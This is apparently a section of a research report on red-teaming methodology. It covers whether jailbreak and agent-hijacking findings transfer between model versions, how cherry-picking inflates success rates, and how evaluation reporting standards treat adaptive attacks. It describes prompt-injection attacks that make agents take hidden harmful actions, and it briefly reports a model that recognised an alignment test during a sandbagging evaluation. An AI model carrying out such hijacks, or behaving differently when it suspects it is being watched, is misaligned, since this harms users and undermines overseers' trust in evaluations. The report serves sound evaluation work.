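Even a complete log describes a search against one version of a model, and developers replace their models often. A finding transfers if it also holds on another model. Many findings don't transfer to the next version. The new version may be safer, but the attacker may also just need a different input, or the original result may have depended heavily on luck.

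### Inputs, methods and conclusions

Suppose the developer of the customer-service chatbot releases a new version. A tester replays the input that produced the password-stealing message, and the new version refuses every time. The tester then reruns the whole search with the same attacker and the same limit of 50 attempts, and gets a similar message on the fourteenth attempt. The method still works on the new version even though the old input doesn't, and it's still true that an attacker with 50 attempts can get such a message. A developer who had only replayed the old input would have thought the problem was fixed.

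The conclusion about risk can also change even if the input still works. For example, if the developer has since given the chatbot access to customers' accounts, the same input could do far more harm.

In the 2025 agent-hijacking experiment, new attacks did far better than known ones against the same target. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar gap between attacks carried over from other models and attacks developed on the target itself. They tried to hijack agents on 80 pairs of user tasks and malicious tasks. GCG, an automated method, needs access to a model's internals, so they ran it on small open models and sent the resulting inputs to GPT-5, where under 1% of trials succeeded. They also ran TAP directly on GPT-5, using an attacker model that revises its inputs after seeing the target's replies,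 and about 5% of trials succeeded. The best version of TAP hijacked 30% of the task pairs at least once in four separate attempts.

Those results come from two different methods, so they don't isolate the benefit of searching on the target. TAP's own results on two targets are more informative. On a small Qwen model, it succeeded in about 45% of trials, often at once and with crude inputs. On GPT-5, its success rate was much lower, crude inputs mostly failed, and the inputs that worked were of a different type. Most of what it found on Qwen therefore didn't transfer, although the method itself still worked.

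### Inputs that fit one model

An automated search keeps any input that works on its target model, including inputs that exploit accidents of that model's training. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 40 open models that accept images and text. An image optimised against one model always worked on that model but hardly ever on another.

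In one experiment, an image made to attack a model early in its training was then tested on later versions of the same model. The version it was made for scored about 87.5% on a measure of how harmful and useful its answers were. A version with three times as much training scored about 40%, against roughly 30% with no attack. Ordinary further training removed most of the effect, although nobody had trained the model to resist the image.

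Optimised images are an extreme case, because the search can adjust every pixel to suit one model. Attacks in ordinary language tend to transfer better. *SoK* found that attacks built on a general strategy, or spread over several turns, worked most consistently across models. But even the attack that transferred best succeeded on other models only about 43% of the time.

Transfer also depends on how alike two models are. Hofer and colleagues took GCG inputs that had worked at least once on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The inputs made for single tasks succeeded in 61% of trials on that model, 25% on a Qwen model eight times the size, and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping only inputs that had worked probably inflates the 61% somewhat. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that attacks transfer better when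 they are stronger on the source model and when the two models represent text more similarly internally. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, attacks found on the imitator transferred better, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. We therefore expect old inputs to keep working more often after a minor update than after a change of generation.

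A model's capability also affects whether an attack works. *JailMeter* (2026) retested known attack methods on several generations of Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. However, smaller models sometimes resisted an attack only because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. A more capable version might understand an input that its predecessor misread, and so be vulnerable to it.

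### Changes the developer makes

Developers collect successful attacks and train new versions to resist them, which is why many old inputs fail on later versions. How much this reduces risk depends on whether the new version has learned to resist a whole class of attacks or only the examples in its training. Replaying the old inputs can't distinguish between these two cases.

A new version can also be easier to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports more detail on the earlier comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, written without feedback from the target, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, but it also faced a newer attacker model.

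The model itself may be unchanged while something around it is different. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, divide changes to a deployed system into three layers:

- **Model:** new weights from further training, or a compressed copy of the old ones.
- **System:** the system prompt, filters, tools, retrieved documents, computing budget, and the rules that decide which model answers a request.
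- **Surface:** differences between the chatbot and the API, or a switch to another model in the middle of a session.

A new filter could block an old input even if the model behind it would still comply. An attacker who found a way past the filter could then exploit the old weakness again, so it matters which layer stopped the input.

### Setups tuned to the old model

Elicitation results can also mislead when a harness tuned for one model is reused on another. Suppose a team spends three weeks adjusting a harness until the old model solves 40% of a set of tasks, then runs the new model in the same harness and gets 42%. The new model seems hardly more capable, but it might have reached 60% if the team had spent three weeks adjusting the harness for it. The AI Security Institute says that because such setups transfer poorly, it is difficult to accumulate insights or apply lessons from one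 context to the next.

Attack benchmarks can also be biased against the models used to develop their attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, chooses its attack settings on about 15 development prompts that it then leaves out of the scored test. Some of its attacks write their prompts by repeatedly querying a model. The paper warns that this could put that model at an unfair disadvantage in the test, because the prompts partly reflect what worked on it.

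Reusing attacks and a harness tuned to the old model makes the new version look both safer and less capable of dangerous tasks than it is.

### Results inflated by selection

A finding can fail on a new version even if nothing about the model has changed. Suppose an attack program produces 1,000 inputs, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tries each one ten times. The chance that a given input succeeds five or more times is only 0.16%:

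Σ C(10, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(10 − j), for j from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016

If a single input has a 0.16% chance of scoring 50% or more, the chance that at least one of 1,000 inputs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^1000, or about 80%. The tester will probably choose the highest-scoring input for the report.

If every input has a 10% success rate, one that scored 50% by chance has an expected score of 10% on a retest. There is a 35% chance that it will fail all ten new tries. If the retest is on a new version, the tester can expect to see a drop from 50% to 10% and may credit the developer with a fix.

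The remedy is to retest the winning input on the old version, with fresh tries, before comparing the versions. Twenty tries are usually enough. An input with a true success rate of 50% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least six times in twenty, while an input with a true rate of 10% has a 1% chance.

### The 2026 agent-hijacking competition

The largest recent body of evidence on transfer comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK's AISI, CAISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000.

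In the 41 scenarios, agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hid it from the user in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a model usually judged the reply. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers switched off external filters, so the results describe the models alone. These conditions were more favourable to attackers than most real ones.

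Participants achieved 8,648 successes and broke every model at least once. The success rate per attempt was 3.2% overall, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read a reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate per submission was 12.8%. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so there were still weaknesses to find when the competition ended.

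To study transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and on two additional ones. The table shows how attacks from some of the source models did.

| Source of the attacks | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | See below | 44–81% |
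| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on many others, while attacks that succeeded against weak models mostly worked on other weak ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

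That explanation is plausible, but participants could also reuse a successful idea on another model. Someone who had already broken several weak models might have tried the same attack on Opus, and that attack would naturally "transfer" back to the weak models. The paper acknowledges that this reuse may inflate the transfer rates. A few people also had a large influence on the results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The most general template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but all 63 attacks that used it came from one person.

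Many attacks failed even when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again on the model they came from. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time at a rate of 50% or a little higher. The competition had recorded each attack because it succeeded, so some of the successes were lucky, as in the example of the 1,000 inputs. We should therefore compare transfer rates with these rerun rates rather than with 100%. The 44–81% transfer rate for attacks on Opus is about what we would expect from running them again on Opus itself.

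The two Gemini models provide the closest thing to a version comparison in the data. The old attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The set included 344 attacks found on 2.5 Pro and none found on 3 Pro, which biases the comparison against the older model. But even if all 344 had worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would still have been about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these inputs much better. Replaying old attacks can't show how well it would resist people searching for new ones.

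### How the competition's data were shared

Gray Swan gave different groups different parts of the data:

- **The public** received the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, but on no closed model.
- **AI companies that took part** received the attacks on their own models and on open models.
- **AISI and CAISI** received everything.

Anyone else can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full set. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that the companies can use their share to train defences, while the attacks they haven't seen keep the benchmark useful. Gray Swan plans to add new scenarios and models every quarter.

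This arrangement lets outsiders run their own attacks under the same conditions, but only the two government institutes can independently check the transfer table. The 95 public attacks are safer to publish because they failed on other models, but for the same reason they provide little evidence of how often attacks transfer. The "no closed model" result also rests on one try per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of the ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time.

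### Why an earlier competition found wide transfer

Results from Gray Swan's previous competition, held in March and April 2025, seem to show the opposite. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes in 44 scenarios. The paper also describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks built from these successes and reports high transfer across models and tasks. A single attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all scenarios, including models that had not been in the competition.

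Much of the contrast comes from how success is counted. In the headline 2025 result, a scenario counts as broken if any of ten attacks works, while the 2026 transfer rates are per attack. If ten attacks each had an independent 16% chance of success, the rate on Gemini 3 Pro in the 2026 test, at least one would work 83% of the time. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5%, at least one would work 22% of the time with ten attacks and 92% with a hundred. The true figures would be lower, because attacks resemble one another and participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Still, a low transfer rate per attack can look like wide transfer when an attacker has many attacks to try.

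The competitions also differed in their attacks and models. The 2025 competition included attacks typed directly into the chat, while in 2026 every attack was hidden in outside data and most also had to go unnoticed by the user. The 2026 models were newer, and several were much harder to break. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the two papers how much each difference mattered.

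However, attacks have consistently transferred from robust models to weaker ones. This happened again in 2025, when models from the same developer also shared weaknesses. An attack's success on a weak or old model is therefore poor evidence that it will work on a strong new one, but an attack that breaks the strongest model available probably works on many others.

### Claims of universal transfer in 2023 and 2024

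Researchers once made much stronger claims about transfer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, optimised short strings of text on small open models and added them to harmful requests sent to commercial ones. The attack succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to PaLM-2, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. These rates count a request as a success if any of several strings worked. The best single short string reached 47% on GPT-3.5. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined as the strings became more closely fitted to the source models, which was an early sign of overfitting.

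In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open models to test whether adversarial strings transfer between models. The strings worked on some, but on average they had no effect on three models whose safety training used human preferences. Strings optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not reliably work even on the 13-billion version. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the original result, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but disputed how far it generalised. The later version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, uses milder wording, describing "poor and inconsistent transfer".

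Meade and colleagues discussed commercial models only briefly, because the developers might have patched them without telling anyone. They also used a model trained to recognise harmful content to judge replies, whereas the 2023 study looked for particular phrases. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching and 2.7% according to a model with detailed scoring instructions.

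### A comparison that separates the causes

To find out why a result changed between versions, an evaluator can replay the old inputs on both versions, then rerun the search on both with equal budgets. Together, the results narrow down the explanation.

| Old inputs on the old version | Old inputs on the new version | New searches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Equally successful on both | Selection inflated the first result, or the "old" version has changed |
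| Work | Fail | Equally successful on both | The inputs fitted the old version, or the developer blocked only those inputs |
| Work | Fail | Less successful on the new version | The new version resists this attacker better |
| Work | Work | Equally successful on both | The weakness remains |

In the invented case, suppose the evaluator replays each of the seven successful inputs 20 times on each version. They work in 84 of 140 tries on the old version and 7 of 140 on the new one. The evaluator then runs new searches, which succeed on 7 of 20 goals on the old version and 6 of 20 on the new one. From the replays alone, the evaluator might conclude that the update fixed nearly everything, but it seems to have barely helped, since new searches succeed almost as often as before.

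Twenty goals are too few to be sure the versions differ, because the difference between 35% and 30% has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 20%, the evaluator would need about 140 goals on each version.

Tests comparing two model versions must differ only in the target model. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods, and a similar change between tests could just as easily reverse the ranking of two versions. One judge should score all the outputs, ideally without knowing which version produced them. Human attackers learn as they go, so half should start with the old version and half with the new one. Both tests should run over the same days.

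Further tests can separate causes that the table groups together. If the developer allows it, the evaluator can switch the filters off to see whether the model or a filter stopped an old input. For elicitation, the evaluator can spend equal time tuning a setup for each version, then run both versions in both setups.

An evaluator can check whether a developer trained only against known attacks by comparing inputs the developer has seen with similar ones it hasn't. The 2026 competition makes this possible. Anthropic, for example, received the attacks on Claude and on open models but not those on Google's models. AISI or CAISI could select attacks from both groups that worked equally well on an old version of Claude and replay them on the next version. If the success rate fell much more for the attacks Anthropic had seen, training on those examples would be a likely reason.

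### Silent updates and withdrawn models

The comparison only works if the evaluator can still access the old version and be sure that it is the same one. A dated version name helps, but many people use a general name that the company redirects to newer models. For example, DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024.

Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers could use to fix a single version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reached was the one in its published safety evaluations. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.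 The study relied on public documents and one person's scoring, which a co-author audited. It measures what companies disclose and doesn't measure how often they change a model.

Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change that materially affects users a silent update. A dated model name offers only partial protection against such changes, because the company can still alter the system prompt, filters or routing behind it. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed reduce randomness within a version but don't prevent the version from changing.

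*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often served models change. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and requested one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. Six of the providers, with 147 services between them, showed 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per service per year.

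Those six providers mainly host open models made by others, so the rate may be different for companies that serve their own. The method also works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of the services on one large gateway did. It can detect a single step of additional training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether a change affects safety. Companies have ordinary reasons for such changes, including faster software, cheaper compressed models and responses to new attacks.

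An evaluator could run a check like this throughout a comparison. Chauvin and colleagues estimate the cost at about 14 cents a year for one service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the task as a statistical test in which false alarms and missed changes both matter. A false alarm would make the evaluator discard good data. If the check detects a change during the searches, the evaluator can report the results from before and after it separately.

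Once a company withdraws a model version, an evaluator can't run new tests on it and can only rescore old outputs from the log. It therefore helps to compare two versions while both are available, as METR did with two early models. An evaluator can also keep a downloaded open model and attack it in every round of testing. If the attacker's success rate on that fixed model stays level while its success rate on the company's models falls, a weaker attacker is unlikely to be the cause of the drop. This check doesn't show whether the old inputs ever worked as often as the first report claimed.

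## What published standards ask for and what they leave out

To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator needs a good record of the first test, which another team may have run a year earlier for a different purpose. Government institutes, researchers and security groups have published guidance on what such a record should contain. They wrote most of it for fixed test suites, and very little of it is mandatory.

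### NIST's draft on benchmarks

NIST released the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. This voluntary guidance draws on the work of CAISI, the NIST centre behind the agent-hijacking experiment. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the document is still a draft as of December 2026.

The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, evaluators should document their test settings, consider publishing per-item results as well as the average, and qualify their claims. The draft lets evaluators choose the number of trials per item by weighing cost against uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers would make repeated trials a basic requirement.

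They also want a firmer rule on releasing transcripts, which the draft treats as an emerging practice. In their own tests of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, a pattern they could not have seen from the final scores. The case for release is even stronger for an adaptive search, because it has no list of inputs to publish beforehand.

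The draft's statistical guidance covers two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. An adaptive search adds a third, the randomness of the search. In the hypothetical case of 7 successes on 20 goals, the first two sources give a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If randomness that affects a whole search adds a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin grows to about 29 points, so a red team could follow the draft's guidance correctly and still report too narrow a margin.

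NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't serve every purpose and expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released two related drafts, which use "SI" (for "super intelligence") where earlier documents used "AI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a task, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

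The other draft, NIST (2026), is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to inform later standards. Red teams could use its terms to describe an attacker consistently, but they would still need guidance on what to report.

### The international network's best practice

The most detailed guidance on keeping records is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and suggests splitting test items into sets for exploration, tuning and evaluation. The network completed it in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it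 as the network's first guidance of this kind.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change they make during elicitation, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they discarded. In the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts, a reader who could see all the scores would know to discount the luckiest prompt's 63% score.

Evaluators should keep full logs of both the model doing the task and the judge scoring it, and label each log with the purpose of the run. They should also record the model version, settings, exact code version and provider. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression, which can affect its capabilities. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with published scores and investigating large gaps. This check is useful, although a gap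 could also come from a difference in harness.

The guidance separates how a model's outputs are produced from how they are scored. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. Adaptive testing could use the same division, with testers free to choose the attacks for each target but using one judge and one definition of success for all targets.

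NAAIMES excludes red teaming from its scope, even when it is automated. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

The exclusion isn't complete, because capability tests can contain a small adaptive search. If a model refuses to answer test questions, an evaluator may look for a way around its safeguards. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document their methods and the effects, but it doesn't specifically ask how many attempts they needed. Suppose two evaluators each reduce refusals from 30% to 5%, one after ten attempts and the other after 1,000. That difference matters a great deal for judging the model's safeguards, though hardly at all for measuring its ability.

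The guidance also lacks a rule for when to stop tuning. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, and an evaluator who preregistered could set the stopping rule in advance. NAAIMES does not specify which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For an adaptive search, the complete log is probably the best choice, since a reader can work out many of the other items from it. The evaluator should also state the stopping rule, because the log may not reveal it.

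### Advice that also covers adversarial tests

Members of the network have published a series of posts to accompany the guidance, one of which covers evaluations of every kind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says that any report should at least explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

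The post comes close to asking for an attempt budget. It notes that a test may represent a user who asks once or one who asks the same question in hundreds of ways to get around a refusal, and that readers need enough information to know how far the results apply. A report that said only "persistent attacker" might satisfy this request without giving the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret a success rate.

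ISED also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Like the NIST draft's statistics, the interval doesn't include the variation between adaptive searches.

For adversarial tests, ISED advises giving different audiences different levels of detail. Developers and government institutes can receive the attack methods through secure channels, while the public gets a general description. Evaluators should withhold from the public any feature of the metrics, protocol or test set that could help someone misuse a model.

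This advice is sensible for the text of an attack. But a cautious developer could use it to justify withholding the number of attempts, on the grounds that knowing 50 attempts are enough would encourage criminals. Readers would lack the figure they need most to interpret the result.

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Outsiders can score published reports against the standard, and companies can adopt it voluntarily using a three-page template. The scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a clear report of a poor test can score well.

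The section on elicitation has three criteria:

- The report specifies the exact version or versions of the model.
- It says which safeguards were active during testing and how the testers adapted their elicitation.
- It describes the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail.

The criterion on safeguards matters because a model may refuse questions it could answer. McCaslin and colleagues cite concerns that companies sometimes publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

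Other criteria cover the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results, and tests under alternative conditions. If a model does the grading, the report should name the model, describe any modifications to it, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those from people or other automated graders.

STREAM also asks companies to report what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. Red teams could easily adopt this. In the invented case, if the developer had stated beforehand that success on more than three of the 20 goals would mean the safeguards were inadequate, it would struggle to describe seven successes as reassuring.

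Version 1 of the standard covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues regard red teaming as a different method that raises many of the same considerations. The standard's summary checklist has no separate item for the budget or the stopping rule. A careful company might report both under elicitation techniques, but the standard's wording, "sufficient detail", allows it to omit them.

Some of the criteria would need only small changes for red teaming. For example, when a report compares a model with people, STREAM asks how the testers recruited those people and got them to perform at their best. If a report answered the same questions about human attackers, readers would learn much of what they need to know about a red team.

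Under the standard, a company leaves dangerous details out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. A red team could do the same with its successful inputs. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not make full replication possible, because the test may have used a private model or harness.

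### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight than the other documents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means the result also holds under real conditions.

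A company can demonstrate reproducibility on a fixed suite by running the same items again. For an adaptive search, meeting the requirement takes little work if the company only has to replay a successful input, but more if it has to rerun the whole search several times.

The requirements for reproducibility and external validity can also conflict. A scripted attacker that sends the same messages every time is highly reproducible, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. A company that made its attacker more predictable to get consistent results would lose external validity and probably find fewer weaknesses. It would make more sense for red-teaming standards to require consistent conclusions across several searches than identical results.

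### A manual for red teams

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual is written directly for adversarial testers and describes an eight-phase method for testing models, applications and AI agents, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation. OWASP says it emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The manual is practical guidance, not a legal requirement.

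A finding is reproducible enough for repairing a system if its input works again on replay. But a security team whose findings all meet this standard can still be unable to tell whether this year's system is harder to break than last year's, because that requires a record of every attempt.

### The documents compared

The table compares the four documents with the most to say about an evaluator's records.

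| Item | NIST draft | NAAIMES | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and stopping | Cost weighed against uncertainty | Reasoning effort and number of trials; no rule for ending the tuning | No separate checklist item for either | Whether the test represents one try or many; no stopping rule |
| Repeats | Number of trials per item | Several trials per item, with the choice documented | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | Confidence intervals |
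| Attacker or harness | Test settings | Each change during elicitation, including discarded settings | Elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail" | Test method; attack details only for trusted parties |
| Judge | Scoring settings | Validation against human labels | Grading process and comparison with other graders | Judge's version and prompt; extent of human checks |
| Logs and version | Results for each item; transcripts as an emerging practice | Full logs, model version, provider and code version | An example item and response; exact model version; active safeguards | Model version and settings |

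Published guidance covers fixed automated tests more fully than other kinds. The NIST draft, the NAAIMES document and STREAM all concentrate on them, and only ISED's broad principles were also written for other kinds of test.

NAAIMES and NIST had practical reasons to begin with automated tests, the easier case, and their choice doesn't mean they consider adaptive testing impossible to standardise. NAAIMES started there because new outside evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and says it may cover other kinds later. NIST describes benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

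The gap is also smaller than the stated scopes suggest. If the evaluator in the invented case followed the NAAIMES guidance anyway, readers would learn the target's version, the provider, the settings and how well the judge agreed with people. The full log would let an outside reviewer count the attempts. The reviewer might still not know whether the evaluator had fixed the limit of 50 in advance, how skilled the attacker was, or whether a second search would have reached the same goals. These items matter most for an adaptive search and least for a fixed suite, so guidance for fixed suites unsurprisingly covers them only briefly.

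### Can adaptive testing be standardised?

One argument against standardising adaptive attacks is that each attack has to suit its target. If a standard had prescribed a single strategy, some of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke would have passed.

A prescribed attack also loses its value once developers train their models to resist it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. Attackers can change their methods in a day, while a standard takes years to agree on and revise. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid approaches to evaluation reporting in general could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

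These are good reasons not to prescribe the attacks, but a standard can still specify what a red team should report. McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what a report of a clinical trial should contain without telling researchers which drug to test. Likewise, a red team could choose every message freely and still report who the attackers were, how many attempts they made on each goal, when they stopped and who judged the results.

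Two teams can fill in the same reporting form and still produce results that aren't comparable. If one team spent ten times as many hours as the other, recording the hours doesn't correct for the difference, but it lets readers see that they shouldn't rank the models by their success rates.

A reporting form can also change how testers work. If a standard asks for the success rate per attempt, a team may avoid attempts that are unlikely to succeed, even though these may be the best way to find an unusual weakness. Asking for the attempts on each goal, without a single overall rate, would reduce this pressure, as would a separate place to report weaknesses that testers found outside the plan.

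Testers can also complete a form without giving useful detail. "Experienced testers used a range of techniques" answers a question about the attacker but wouldn't help anyone rerun the search. Fields that require exact attempt counts, hours, dates and versions leave less room for vagueness. Expertise is harder to record, because a form can cover a tester's experience and tools but not why they saw a promising lead in a particular refusal.

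A standard can also cover parts of how a test is run, such as the goals, the judge, the budget and the stopping rule, because these can be set before anyone knows which attack will work.

The objection therefore applies to a standard list of attacks but largely not to a standard report format. This reply would be stronger if an independent team used a report in that format to rerun the search and got a similar success rate. Such a trial would also show which fields the second team needed, so the standard could omit the rest.

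ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more, and mentions one from CAISI, but says that templates must stay flexible. A short set of required fields followed by free text would be a reasonable compromise for adaptive testing. A red team with a week before a release could fill in the number of attempts, hours spent, stopping rule, judge and model version in an hour or two if it had kept a log from the start.

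## What laboratories and evaluators report in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have written advice on running and reporting safety tests. OpenAI recommends a fuller account of the search budget than the NIST draft or STREAM does. Published results often contain much less than such advice recommends, and companies can't safely publish everything. Since autumn 2026, some companies have let outside evaluators see internal records that are not public.

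### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators on 29 May 2026. In it, the company distinguishes three kinds of claim, each with its own type of harness and list of evidence.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Harness and tools; elicitation advice; budget allowed; tokens, cost and time used; why the setup suits the claim |
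| One system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a set of standard ones chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget and cost; known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | Behaviour tested; safeguard settings; attack strategy; harness; budget or effort |

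For long tasks, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the budget for turns, tokens, attempts and retries, elapsed time, and cost. It also wants them to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals.

The lists have gaps for adaptive testing. The evidence listed for a safeguard claim doesn't include who or what judged the outputs, although the evidence listed for a comparison includes the scoring method. The lists have no separate item for the stopping rule or for repeats of the whole search. OpenAI makes its requirements subject to security and confidentiality concerns. It doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer didn't intend.

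OpenAI asks anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, so that each report includes a result from an interface customers are likely to use. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Other teams could easily repeat the comparison, but a harness built by OpenAI may suit OpenAI's models better. Running the same comparison in another company's harness would show how much the choice of harness affects the results.

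OpenAI's account of a test by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, shows why evidence of validity matters. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, by putting it in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100% on the three tasks. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The scores alone would probably reassure readers too much, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

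### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) advises on how to design, run and report tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic treats this tendency as separate from capability. The tests might cover deliberate misuse or innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

The company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The design of an adaptive test includes the attacker, the budget and the judge.

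Anthropic summarizes a safety test as the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" That question suits a fixed list of inputs. In an adaptive search, testers also need to ask how much effort it takes to find an input that makes the model do the wrong thing.

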